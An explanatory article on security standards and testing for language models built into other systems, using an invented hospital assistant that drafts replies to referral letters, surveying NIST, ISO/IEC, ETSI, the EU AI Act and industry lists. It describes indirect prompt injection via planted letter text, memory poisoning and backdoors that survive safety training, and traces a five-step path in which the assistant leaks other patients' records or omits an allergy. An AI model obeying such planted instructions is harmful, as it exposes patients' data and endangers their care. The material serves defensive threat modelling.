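# Security standards and security testing for large language models built into other systems

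## Language models inside other systems, and why they need their own security rules

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on text. On its own, it can only take in text and return more text. Organisations in health, finance, industry and government now connect LLMs to their data, software and users, so a model's output can open a file, send an email or change a database entry. This is called integration, and it exposes an organisation to attacks that ordinary software standards were not written to address. Security standards for integrated LLMs set out what the people who build and run these systems should do about such attacks, and security tests check whether those measures work.

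### What integration adds to a bare model

An LLM takes its input as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. The software around the model turns it into an assistant. The application's builder usually writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the software puts before the user's input. A retrieval step may search the organisation's documents and add the relevant passages to the input. Tools are functions that the software runs when the model's output calls for them, such as a database lookup or a payment. Some systems also have a memory, which is text that the software saves from one session and adds to the input in later ones. Permissions determine what the tools can access. An LLM with software that lets it act through tools is called an *agent*.

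The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many attacks on LLM applications to these additions. In an agent, they form a loop in which the model's output triggers a tool and the tool's result goes back into the model's input, so hostile text picked up at one step can steer the next.

The example from here on is an invented hospital with an assistant that reads incoming referral letters, looks up the patient's record and drafts a reply, which a doctor checks before it goes out. The hospital rents the model from the company that trained it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, calls that company a developer and the hospital the system operator, the organisation that deploys the model in its own infrastructure. Anyone outside the hospital who has the address can send it a letter. In the first build,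 the lookup tool can open any patient's record because that was the easy way to set it up.

### One channel for instructions and data

The system prompt, the letter and the patient's record all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. The hospital intends the system prompt as instructions and the rest as material to work on, but nothing in the sequence enforces that difference.

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem before, called SQL injection. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A careless program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, and if the visitor typed a fragment of SQL, the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a value to fill the blank, never as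 a command.

NIST calls the flaw in LLM applications similar to the one behind SQL injection, because both involve mixing data with instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the same cause, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that the same remedy will work. David C published the piece in December 2025 after noticing how many web-security specialists assumed the two problems were alike. A database handles commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce the separation. Inside an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'", and David C concludes that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

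Chat models do have markers for this. Developers wrap each stretch of text in a role label, such as one for the user's words and another for a retrieved web page, and train the model to give the labels different authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines what happens to those labels inside the network. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. When the researchers put the whole conversation under the user label, those passages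 still registered as reasoning at 85% and as user text at only 2%.

So the style of the text almost entirely outweighed its label. The gardening case comes from one open model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others, and planted instructions succeeded more often when the confusion was stronger. At the hospital, a passage in a letter that sounds like a request from staff may therefore carry some of the authority of one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accordingly treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

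Could better training close the gap? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that for the usual kind of model it cannot do so completely. Their argument starts from the fact that the model turns each token into a vector, and the word "write" gets the same vector in the hospital's instructions as in a stranger's letter. Anyone who tries to tell trusted from untrusted text by the vectors alone must sometimes be wrong. If both kinds are equally common, the error rate of the best possible guesser is

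$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two kinds of text give identical distributions of vectors) to 1 (the distributions do not overlap at all). At a TV of 0.9 the guesser errs on one item in twenty, and an attacker can go looking for that one.

Attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different places in its input, feeds untrusted text into the same computation that decides whether the model refuses a request or calls a tool. Anyone can encode the same content in endlessly many ways, so no finite amount of training can guarantee that the model will treat them all the same. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the model can guarantee that its decisions depend only on the meaning of untrusted text, not on its encoding.

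This result is narrower than the claim that prompt injection is unsolvable. The proof assumes that trusted and untrusted text overlap deeper in the network, where the vectors have absorbed their context. The property it concerns is also not quite the one the hospital wants, since a model that obeyed every command in every letter, however encoded, would satisfy it. And the lack of a guarantee does not show how often attacks succeed. The most useful part is probably the list of designs that the theorem does not cover, which includes models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate parts, and systems in which a program outside the model decides which tool calls to allow. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, a class of flaw in which a computer runs an attacker's data as code. Containing those took roughly three decades of layered defences in hardware,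 operating systems and programming languages.

Some researchers are trying to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens, so that "write" in a letter has a different vector from "write" in an instruction. Models with this change separated the two better even without any safety training. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) trains models on text with explicit tags around instructions and data, including examples with up to three competing instructions. Either approach may make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither gives the hospital an equivalent of the parameterised query. The rotated vectors still go through the same attention layers, and a tag works only as well as the model has learned to use it.

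David C proposes a different comparison, the *confused deputy*, which is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable" one. Its designer should therefore treat whatever an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call as the worst case.

Suppose somebody sends the hospital a letter that looks like a routine referral but contains instructions for the assistant buried in its text. The sender has no account at the hospital and never touches its network, but the assistant already has all the access the attack needs. If the assistant follows the planted text, the lookup tool may open the records of unrelated patients, and the draft may carry their details to a return address that the attacker chose. The doctor who checks the draft might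 well notice a stranger's name, but would find it much harder to notice that the draft leaves out an allergy or understates how urgent the case is. If the assistant has a memory, the planted text could also affect how it handles later letters.

### The main attacks

The letter is a case of *indirect prompt injection*. A prompt injection is text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the text is in a document, email or web page that the system reads. The victim is often the person using the system. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents.

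In *direct prompt injection*, the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to override those of the application's builder. At the hospital, the attacker would have to be a member of staff or someone with a stolen login, but with a public chatbot, anyone who opens the page can try it.

*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when an attacker slips malicious data into a model's training data. It can make the model generally worse or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular word or phrase triggers. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks in which poisoning only 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to degrade a medical model's output.

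*Leakage* means that the system discloses information to someone who should not have it. Models memorise some of their training data, and an attacker can sometimes extract it word for word or work out whether a certain person's record was in the training set. Customer data can leak more directly, because the software has just placed it in the model's input. NIST notes that asking the model can be enough to obtain database rows it was only supposed to summarise.

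*Model theft* means copying a model, or learning enough about it to build a working imitation. An attacker may steal the model's files, or send it many queries and infer its properties from the answers, which NIST calls model extraction. It is often a step towards other attacks on the model, which can be stronger when the attacker knows its internals.

A *supply-chain compromise* enters the system through something its operator got from others, such as a ready-made model, a dataset or a plug-in. Ordinary software has the same problem, but a tampered model is harder to inspect than tampered code. Researchers cited by NIST found backdoors that survived both further training by the model's next user and additional safety training.

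These names come from official taxonomies that are still changing, and NIST (2026) released a new draft, centred on agents, for comment in November. The older vocabulary still has some use. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) took the ten LLM risks listed by OWASP, a community project on software security, and looked for matches in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. They found at least one for nine of the ten. But they observe that earlier surveys of web security generally assume that software processes its input deterministically and that the line between trusted and untrusted parts is clear, which does not carry over to LLMs. ETSI takes a similar position, treating AI security as a subset of cybersecurity but naming indirect prompt injection and data poisoning among the reasons for a separate document. The hospital still needs its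 passwords, patches and backups in addition to the rules for LLMs.

### Security and the wider question of good output

A security problem, as the term is used here, involves an attacker. If the assistant misreads a letter and drafts the wrong dose, the hospital has a safety problem. The same draft is a security problem if somebody wrote the letter to cause that error. Replies that are systematically worse for some groups of patients raise a question of fairness, which also involves no attacker.

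The distinction matters most for testing. The hospital can measure how often the assistant makes mistakes by running it on a representative sample of ordinary letters. That error rate is of little use for judging security, because an attacker keeps trying different letters until one works and then sends that one. A system that handles 999 out of 1,000 ordinary letters correctly can still be easy to attack.

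Not everyone separates false output from security risks. Chen and colleagues include hallucination (fluent but false output) and bias among data security risks, reasoning that both often start with flawed training data. Misinformation was the only OWASP risk for which Singh and colleagues found no match in the weakness catalogue, which suggests that it fits poorly in a list of security flaws. Operators have to deal with false output either way, but a document that classifies it as a security risk can lead readers to think that an accuracy test also covers attacks.

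### Frameworks, standards, controls, benchmarks and conformity assessments

People use these words loosely, so a supplier may offer one thing while the buyer believes they have received another. It helps to follow one requirement all the way through.

A framework is an organised set of requirements or recommendations for managing security. It may be official guidance, an industry document or a formal standard, which is a framework that a recognised standards body has adopted by its own procedure. ETSI's document is a standard, and it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires developers and system operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of granting them.

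The requirement does not specify how to comply. A control is the specific measure an organisation takes to do so. The hospital, for example, might rebuild its lookup tool to open only the record of the patient the letter concerns. Ordinary code that the model cannot override would enforce this limit. A safeguard is a technical control on the model, its input, its output or its actions. The rebuilt tool is therefore a safeguard as well as a control, while staff training is only a control because it is not technical.

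A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring them, so that different systems can be compared. For the hospital, it might consist of a few hundred prepared letters, some of them hostile, and a count of how often a draft contains another patient's data. A benchmark sets no requirements, and a good score shows only how the system did on those letters.

A conformity assessment checks whether a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements, and ends in a declaration that it does. ETSI has a separate document on how to assess systems against its standard. An assessor at the hospital would ask what the lookup tool can open, whether the assistant needs that much access, and where the risk assessment is. The hospital could pass on every point and an attacker could still succeed with a well-made letter about the right patient, because the requirement concerns permissions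 and the attacker would be misusing one that the assistant needs. According to the standard, a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after controls are in place.

Before the assistant starts reading real letters, therefore, the hospital has to work out what a security framework for such a system must contain, who supplies one, and which tests would give good reason to believe that a system built to that framework can withstand an attacker.

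## Who writes the standards and which documents apply

About ten bodies have written documents that the hospital could use to secure its assistant, and nearly all the documents are voluntary. A voluntary document becomes binding on an organisation when a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it. Colorado's first AI law, for example, gave companies a defence in court if they followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) notes that the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, so companies relying on the defence had to check whether they still had one.

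### NIST in the United States

NIST publishes guidance but cannot enforce it. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems*, a 2026 slide deck, describes the US approach to international standards as "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary".

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. The framework sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists seven qualities of a trustworthy system, only one of which is security and resilience. The Generative AI Profile followed on 26 July 2024 and lists twelve risks that generative models create or make worse, along with more than 200 suggested actions. Organisations cannot be certified against either document. In January 2025 the White House rescinded the order that had promoted the framework, but Dhiman points out that the framework still stands, and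 NIST is revising it. The framework could help the hospital decide who is responsible for the assistant, but it would not determine which records the lookup tool may open.

Two other NIST projects deal with security more directly. The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which many companies already use, to AI. NIST issued a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held a workshop on the profile in January 2026. The second project is a planned series of overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies have to use for their own systems. Each overlay selects and adjusts controls for one kind of AI system.

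NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned use cases. The hospital would want the one for organisations that adapt and use an LLM assistant, and perhaps the one for single agents. The others cover predictive models, groups of agents, and developers. As of its update on 20 October 2026, the page offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive models from January 2026, so there was no finished overlay for LLM assistants.

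Finding these documents now requires searching under two names. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST therefore renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October. It did not alter documents it had already issued, so the project page has the new name but links to papers with the old one.

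Elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any human. In US official documents since September it can mean any AI at all: one of the overlay use cases is now "Predictive SI", and a model that scores transactions for fraud would count. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) in *What's In A Name?*

### ISO and IEC

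ISO and IEC are international bodies whose members are national standards organisations, and they issue many of their computing standards jointly. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI. It has 38 controls under nine objectives, and accredited bodies can certify an organisation against it. The certificate covers the organisation's processes, so in principle the hospital could hold one while its lookup tool still opened every patient's record, if it had assessed that risk and properly accepted it.

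ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to the hospital's problem. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026 for organisations of any size that develop or use AI systems. It is meant to help them understand what AI-specific attacks can do at every stage of a system's life, and how to detect and mitigate them. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary on a specialist website, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. Each gets about a page on what the attack is, what it could lead to, and what to do about it.

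The standard gives only information and advice, so organisations cannot be certified against it. ISO27001security also says that it concentrates on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely disregards design flaws, bugs and insiders. Leaving out accidents is reasonable in a document about attacks, but the limited coverage of insiders is a bigger problem for the hospital, where any member of staff can type instructions directly into the assistant.

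### ETSI and the UK code

ETSI published its baseline standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. It is based on the UK government's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which came out in January 2025. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification within a few months and then into a full European standard. The standard has 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* adds that it covers deep neural networks, including generative AI, in systems meant for real use, and that vendors, integrators and operators can all work from it.

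Following EN 304 223 is voluntary too. Its "shall" requirements bind only an organisation that claims to conform.

### The EU AI Act's cybersecurity duty

The AI Act, a law that entered into force in August 2024, applies most of its requirements to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, which lists areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I.

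Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout its life. Under the article's fifth paragraph, the system must withstand attempts by outsiders to change its use, output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, there must be measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for

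- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components that go into training
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

Prompt injection is not on the list by name. The planted instructions in a referral letter fit best under inputs designed to make the model err, but that wording comes from research on classifiers, where an attacker might alter a picture until the model mislabels it. An assistant that follows instructions planted in a letter makes a rather different kind of mistake. A court would probably still find the letter covered, given the general duty in the paragraph's opening words.

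No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. It was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk through Annex I.

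Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt from the requirements until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model of system, so a vendor who lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling identical ones. Vendors and regulators will probably argue about how much a language model can change before the change counts as significant. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. For Annex I products, the Commission can also limit individual requirements, including Article 15, where the product's own law already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

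### How a standard comes to count as proof

Article 15 sets out what a provider must achieve, and a *harmonised standard* specifies how to achieve it. If a high-risk system conforms to such a standard, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Authorities can rebut this *presumption of conformity*. Providers may choose another route, but they must justify it themselves.

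A standards body cannot give its own work this status, as ETSI (2025) explains in a mapping of its standards to the AI Act. The European Commission must first request the standard, and for the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that work together on AI. The Commission checks each standard they publish against the law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it then submits those that reflect the law accurately for reference in the EU's Official Journal, and that reference creates the presumption of conformity.

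EN 304 223 does not have this status. The title "European Standard" describes how a standards body adopted the text, not its legal effect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, counts one harmonised standard under the Act so far, which covers quality management. This is EN 18286, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its Official Journal reference on 19 October. A supplier's claim that its product conforms to EN 304 223 may therefore be true and useful to the hospital, but it does not follow that the product satisfies Article 15.

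The standard meant to support Article 15 is prEN 18282, where "pr" marks a draft. Work on it began in October 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a web page by DIN, the German standards institute. CEN and CENELEC sent a draft out for comment in May 2026, and Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official portal for standards, lists the standard as still in development.

Judging by its contents list, CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives more space to the threats listed in Article 15 than to threats to generative models. The clause on measures covers data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws in turn, with separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling. These five items and five verbs come from Article 15. Threats to generative models, including LLMs, come last, in a clause with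 no subdivisions that begins on page 35, and the next chapter begins on page 36. That clause may add detail by referring to others, but a provider of an LLM system should not expect this standard to supply most of the guidance it needs.

A high-risk AI system can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. If the system meets those requirements, the law treats it as meeting Article 15's too, as far as the product's EU declaration of conformity covers them. Standards for this route are just beginning to appear, and the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first to 18 November 2026.

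The company that trained the hospital's model has its own duties under the Act as the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission had not requested any standards for such models by October 2026 and instead refers their providers to a code of practice. The European Parliament notes that the code, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity.

### Singapore, China and the industry bodies

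Singapore's TR 147:2026, *Cybersecurity practices for large language model applications*, has the title that fits the hospital best. "TR" stands for technical reference, which Singapore issues when industry needs something before a full standard is ready. Singapore Standards eShop (2026) describes TR 147 as an 85-page document for organisations that develop, deploy, integrate or maintain LLM-based systems, whether in-house or through contractors. It covers risks from datasets, model files, open-source tools, infrastructure and the systems around the model. It covers ethics, transparency and explainability only where they bear directly on security. Organisations can adapt its recommendations to their size and tolerance for risk.

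China's GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but China also regulates generative AI services for the public by law, and providers can expect officials to judge them by standards of this kind. "Security" is broader in this standard than in the other documents and includes what a model may say about politics, so a foreign buyer cannot treat conformity as evidence about prompt injection alone.

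The industry bodies have no official standing, but security teams probably use their documents more than any of the standards. OWASP published its first list of ten LLM risks in August 2023 and has revised it since. In December 2025 it added a separate list for agents. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS includes case studies but sets no requirements. The Cloud Security Alliance, an association of cloud companies and their customers, released its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. It is a long list of control objectives mapped to other frameworks, which saves work for a supplier answering several customers' questionnaires.

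| Document | Issued by | Status in December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, January 2023 | In use, under revision | Voluntary |
| Generative AI Profile | NIST, July 2024 | In use | Voluntary |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST, December 2025 | Draft | Voluntary |
| SP 800-53 overlays (COSAiS, now COSIS) | NIST, from August 2025 | In development, no finished overlay | Guidance; the catalogue behind it binds US federal agencies |
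| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, December 2023 | Published | Voluntary, with certification |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC, October 2026 | Published | Voluntary guidance |
| Code of practice for the cyber security of AI | UK government, January 2025 | Published | Voluntary |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI, December 2025 | Published | Voluntary, no presumption of conformity |
| EN 18286 (quality management) | CEN and CENELEC, 2026 | Harmonised since October 2026 | Voluntary, gives a presumption of conformity |
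| prEN 18282 (cybersecurity) | CEN and CENELEC, May 2026 | Draft | None yet |
| TR 147:2026 | Singapore, 2026 | Current | Voluntary recommendations |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | China, 2025 | In effect since November 2025 | Recommended, alongside binding rules |
| Top 10 lists | OWASP, from August 2023 | In use, revised periodically | None |
| ATLAS | MITRE, from 2021 | In use, updated continually | None |
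| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance, July 2025 | In use | None |

### Slow consensus and fast lists

ISO and IEC began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022 and finished in October 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so most of the systems the standard now covers probably did not exist when work on it began. OWASP published its first list about three months after starting.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for European standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. The European Parliament gives the next deadline as August 2025, while a timeline from the Council of the EU gives August 2026. The cybersecurity standard missed both. The European Union names the late standards among its reasons for postponing the high-risk requirements.

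Standards take this long because national bodies comment and vote on the drafts, and a committee has to deal with the objections. The published standard has settled definitions, fixed wording and a known procedure for changing it, so a legislator can refer to it in a law and a hospital's lawyer can refer to it in a contract. OWASP lists, which are not made for this purpose, name risks without stating what anyone must do about them, so "OWASP-compliant" in a sales brochure has no fixed meaning.

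To speed up delayed AI Act standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that these standards could skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. If a standard skipped the vote, comments from the enquiry would wait for its next version. A provider could therefore gain a presumption of conformity from a text with faults that reviewers had already pointed out, unless the Commission caught them in its own check. The quality management standard did go to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

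A standards process can be slow without being open. The enquiry on prEN 18282 was public, but DIN charged at least €149.80 for a copy of the draft. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more transparency in how these standards are developed. OWASP's lists and MITRE's catalogue are free, and anyone can propose changes to them.

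The wait for a formal standard is easiest to defend where the result has legal effect. A harmonised cybersecurity standard will determine what thousands of providers build, so a year spent on objections is reasonable. Four years for ISO/IEC 27090 are harder to justify, since organisations can ignore its advice as freely as they can ignore OWASP's. Its main advantage is stable wording that a buyer in one country can cite to a supplier in another. ETSI's route looks better than either extreme. The UK government wrote a complete text, ETSI put it through its procedure, and going from UK code to European standard took eleven months.

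An operator can take its requirements from a standard and use the industry lists to keep its knowledge of attacks current, as long as any contract specifies which edition applies.

### Choosing documents for the hospital

The choice depends on the organisation's role, the place where the system runs, the sector, and whether anybody needs a certificate.

The documents use different words for the hospital's role. ETSI would call the hospital the system operator. The AI Act distinguishes a *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name, from a *deployer*, who uses it. The hospital rents the model but built the assistant around it, so under the Act it is probably the provider of the assistant. If the assistant were high-risk, the hospital would have to meet the duty in Article 15, unless it had bought a finished product and used it under the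 vendor's name, in which case the vendor would have that duty.

If the hospital is in an EU country, the AI Act applies, and the hospital has to decide whether the assistant is high-risk. The high-risk examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include robot-assisted surgery and systems that help decide who gets access to essential services. A tool that drafts replies for a doctor to check is probably neither. If the hospital later let the assistant rank referrals by urgency, it would have to reassess the risk and might well reach a different answer. It should record its reasoning now, while the people who made the decision still remember it.

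A hospital in Britain would start from the UK code, which has the same 13 principles as the ETSI standard. A private hospital in the United States could use the NIST documents, and one in Singapore would use TR 147. In every country, hospitals must also follow health-sector rules on patient data and medical devices, whatever they decide about the voluntary documents.

The hospital probably needs no certificate, since no customer or regulator has asked for one. It might reasonably ask the model's supplier for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, as evidence that the supplier manages AI risk in an orderly way. The hospital would learn little from the certificate about how the assistant handles a hostile letter.

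The hospital should therefore take its requirements from EN 304 223. It can use ISO/IEC 27090 or TR 147 for explanation, and the OWASP lists and ATLAS to keep up with attacks. Someone should also track prEN 18282 in case the assistant becomes high-risk.

One risk would still be missing. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations with the security goals of a rented model, and found that none covers *service integrity* from the customer's side. Service integrity means that the customer gets the model it is paying for, at the published price. For every request $x$ the customer makes, the first half of that condition is

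$$D\big(S(x),\, M^*(x)\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $M^*(x)$ is the distribution of answers from the model in the contract, $S(x)$ is the distribution of answers that the service really returns, $D$ measures how far apart they are, and $\epsilon$ is the difference the customer will tolerate. A supplier that quietly switches to a cheaper model breaks this condition, and the hospital's earlier security tests would then describe a model it no longer uses. Research offers little help so far: of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, only 13.3% dealt mainly with service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability. The hospital will have to put the point in its contract, with a duty on the supplier to give notice before it changes the model.

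## Describing the system and the attacks it faces

EN 304 223 requires the hospital to give its assistant only the permissions it needs. Nobody can check that until someone has written down what the assistant connects to, whose text it reads and what an attacker might want from it. Security engineers call this description a *threat model*. The hospital needs one before it chooses controls or plans tests, because both have to be designed for particular threats and attackers.

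### Drawing the data flows

Describing the system starts with a diagram of every route data takes into, through and out of it. At the hospital, a letter arrives by email or as a scan. Software extracts the text, adds it to the system prompt and sends both to the model, which runs on the supplier's computers. The model may call the lookup tool, which adds a patient's record to the model's input. The model then writes a draft, a doctor approves it, and the mail system sends it.

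Next, the team marks the *trust boundaries*, the places where data passes between parts that different people control. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) models a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. It places eight boundaries in the system and treats every data flow across one as a possible route of attack. The referral assistant has at least four: between the sender and the mail system, between the hospital and the model's supplier, between the model and the records, and between the approved draft and the outside world.

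The team also notes who could have written each piece of text that reaches the model. Hospital staff wrote the system prompt, and anyone with the address can send a letter. The patient record contains earlier letters, scanned forms and notes of what patients said, so an attacker's text may already be in it, even though the record looks internal. If the assistant has a memory, it is no more trustworthy than the letters whose contents it stores.

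Finally, the team lists what the model can read and do. The list should be based on the tools' actual permissions, not the designers' intentions. In the first build, it must include all patient records, although the assistant needs only one at a time. It should also include outgoing letters because the assistant writes the text and perhaps the address, even though it cannot send mail by itself.

### Describing the attacker

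NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists four goals an attacker of generative AI may have: to make the system unavailable, to make it produce what the attacker wants (an integrity violation), to obtain private information, or to get round the owner's restrictions on its use.

They also distinguish four kinds of access. An attacker may control some of the training data, send queries to the model, alter the model itself, or control a resource the model will read, such as a document. An attacker who sends the hospital a letter needs only the last kind. Attackers' knowledge of the model ranges from full knowledge, including its internal parameters, to almost none. The hospital should probably assume that an outsider knows roughly how the assistant works, because system prompts leak and former staff remember details.

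The number of attempts is not one of the taxonomy's dimensions, but it can matter just as much. If each letter has an independent chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance that at least one of $n$ letters succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each letter has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends a hundred has a 63% chance that at least one works. An attacker who sees the replies can learn from the failures and do better.

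The hospital can now describe one attacker in enough detail for a tester to act on. The attacker is an outsider without an account who wants other patients' details, knows roughly how the assistant works, and can send a hundred letters over several months.

### Three catalogues of attacks

A team that relies on its own imagination will miss attacks, so it should check its threat model against the public catalogues.

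OWASP's two lists are the quickest to use, since each has ten entries and a team can go through both in a meeting. Prompt injection comes first on the list for LLM applications. The list for agents includes memory and context poisoning, in which an attacker's text enters something the agent stores and uses again, so one hostile letter could fall under both lists. According to *OWASP ASI06* (2026), an explanation by the software vendor Vectorize, an ordinary prompt injection ends with the session, while poisoned memory can take effect days or weeks later. Vectorize also cites academic studies in which memory poisoning succeeded 80% to over 99% of the time. The attack is practical, though the rate for any particular product could be much lower.

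MITRE ATLAS is better for working out the order of an attack. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at successive stages, and links them to mitigations. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE created it because traditional security models miss some of the attack paths that AI introduces. MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The mapping identified chokepoints, which are techniques that the attackers relied on and where one defence can stop several attacks.

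ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A team short of time can start with the techniques that have stronger evidence. The catalogue grew from 66 techniques in version 5.0.0, from autumn 2025, to 84 in version 5.1.0 that November, by the count in Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, so a threat model should record which version the team used.

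NIST's taxonomy is the most useful for describing attacks in writing, because it defines its terms and numbers its attacks. In the 2025 edition, indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015 and appears under availability, integrity and privacy. A hospital team that had thought only about leaks would see that it also needs to consider attacks on availability and integrity. NIST's November 2026 draft, SP 2400-102, adds a separate index of attacks on agents, which would suit the hospital's assistant better. Comments are open until 18 December, so the entries may still change.

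### One attack path through the hospital

The catalogues cover attacks on systems in general. To find out what its own system allows, the hospital has to trace an attack across its diagram. For the outsider described above, the path has five steps:

1. The attacker sends a referral letter with instructions for the assistant in its text. The hospital could accept letters only from practices it knows, which would stop a stranger but not someone using a practice's stolen email account.
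2. The software extracts the text and adds it to the model's input. Removing invisible text at this point would catch instructions in white type, but not instructions written as ordinary sentences.
3. The model follows the instructions and asks for other patients' records. Training and filters make this less likely without ruling it out.
4. The lookup tool opens those records. A tool that can open only the record of the patient the letter concerns would break the path here, whatever the model asked for.
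5. The draft carries the details to a return address that the attacker chose, and a busy doctor approves it. The path breaks here if the mail system takes addresses only from the hospital's own directory.

Steps 4 and 5 are the best places to act because ordinary code can enforce the limit there. The hospital needs both controls because, if the model identifies the patient from the letter, an attacker can name the victim in it and the restricted tool will open that record. The fixed address then keeps the details from reaching the attacker.

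Neither control helps against an attacker who wants the draft to leave out an allergy. That attack needs no extra record or false address, so the hospital has to trace it as a separate path.

### Mistakes that hide a path

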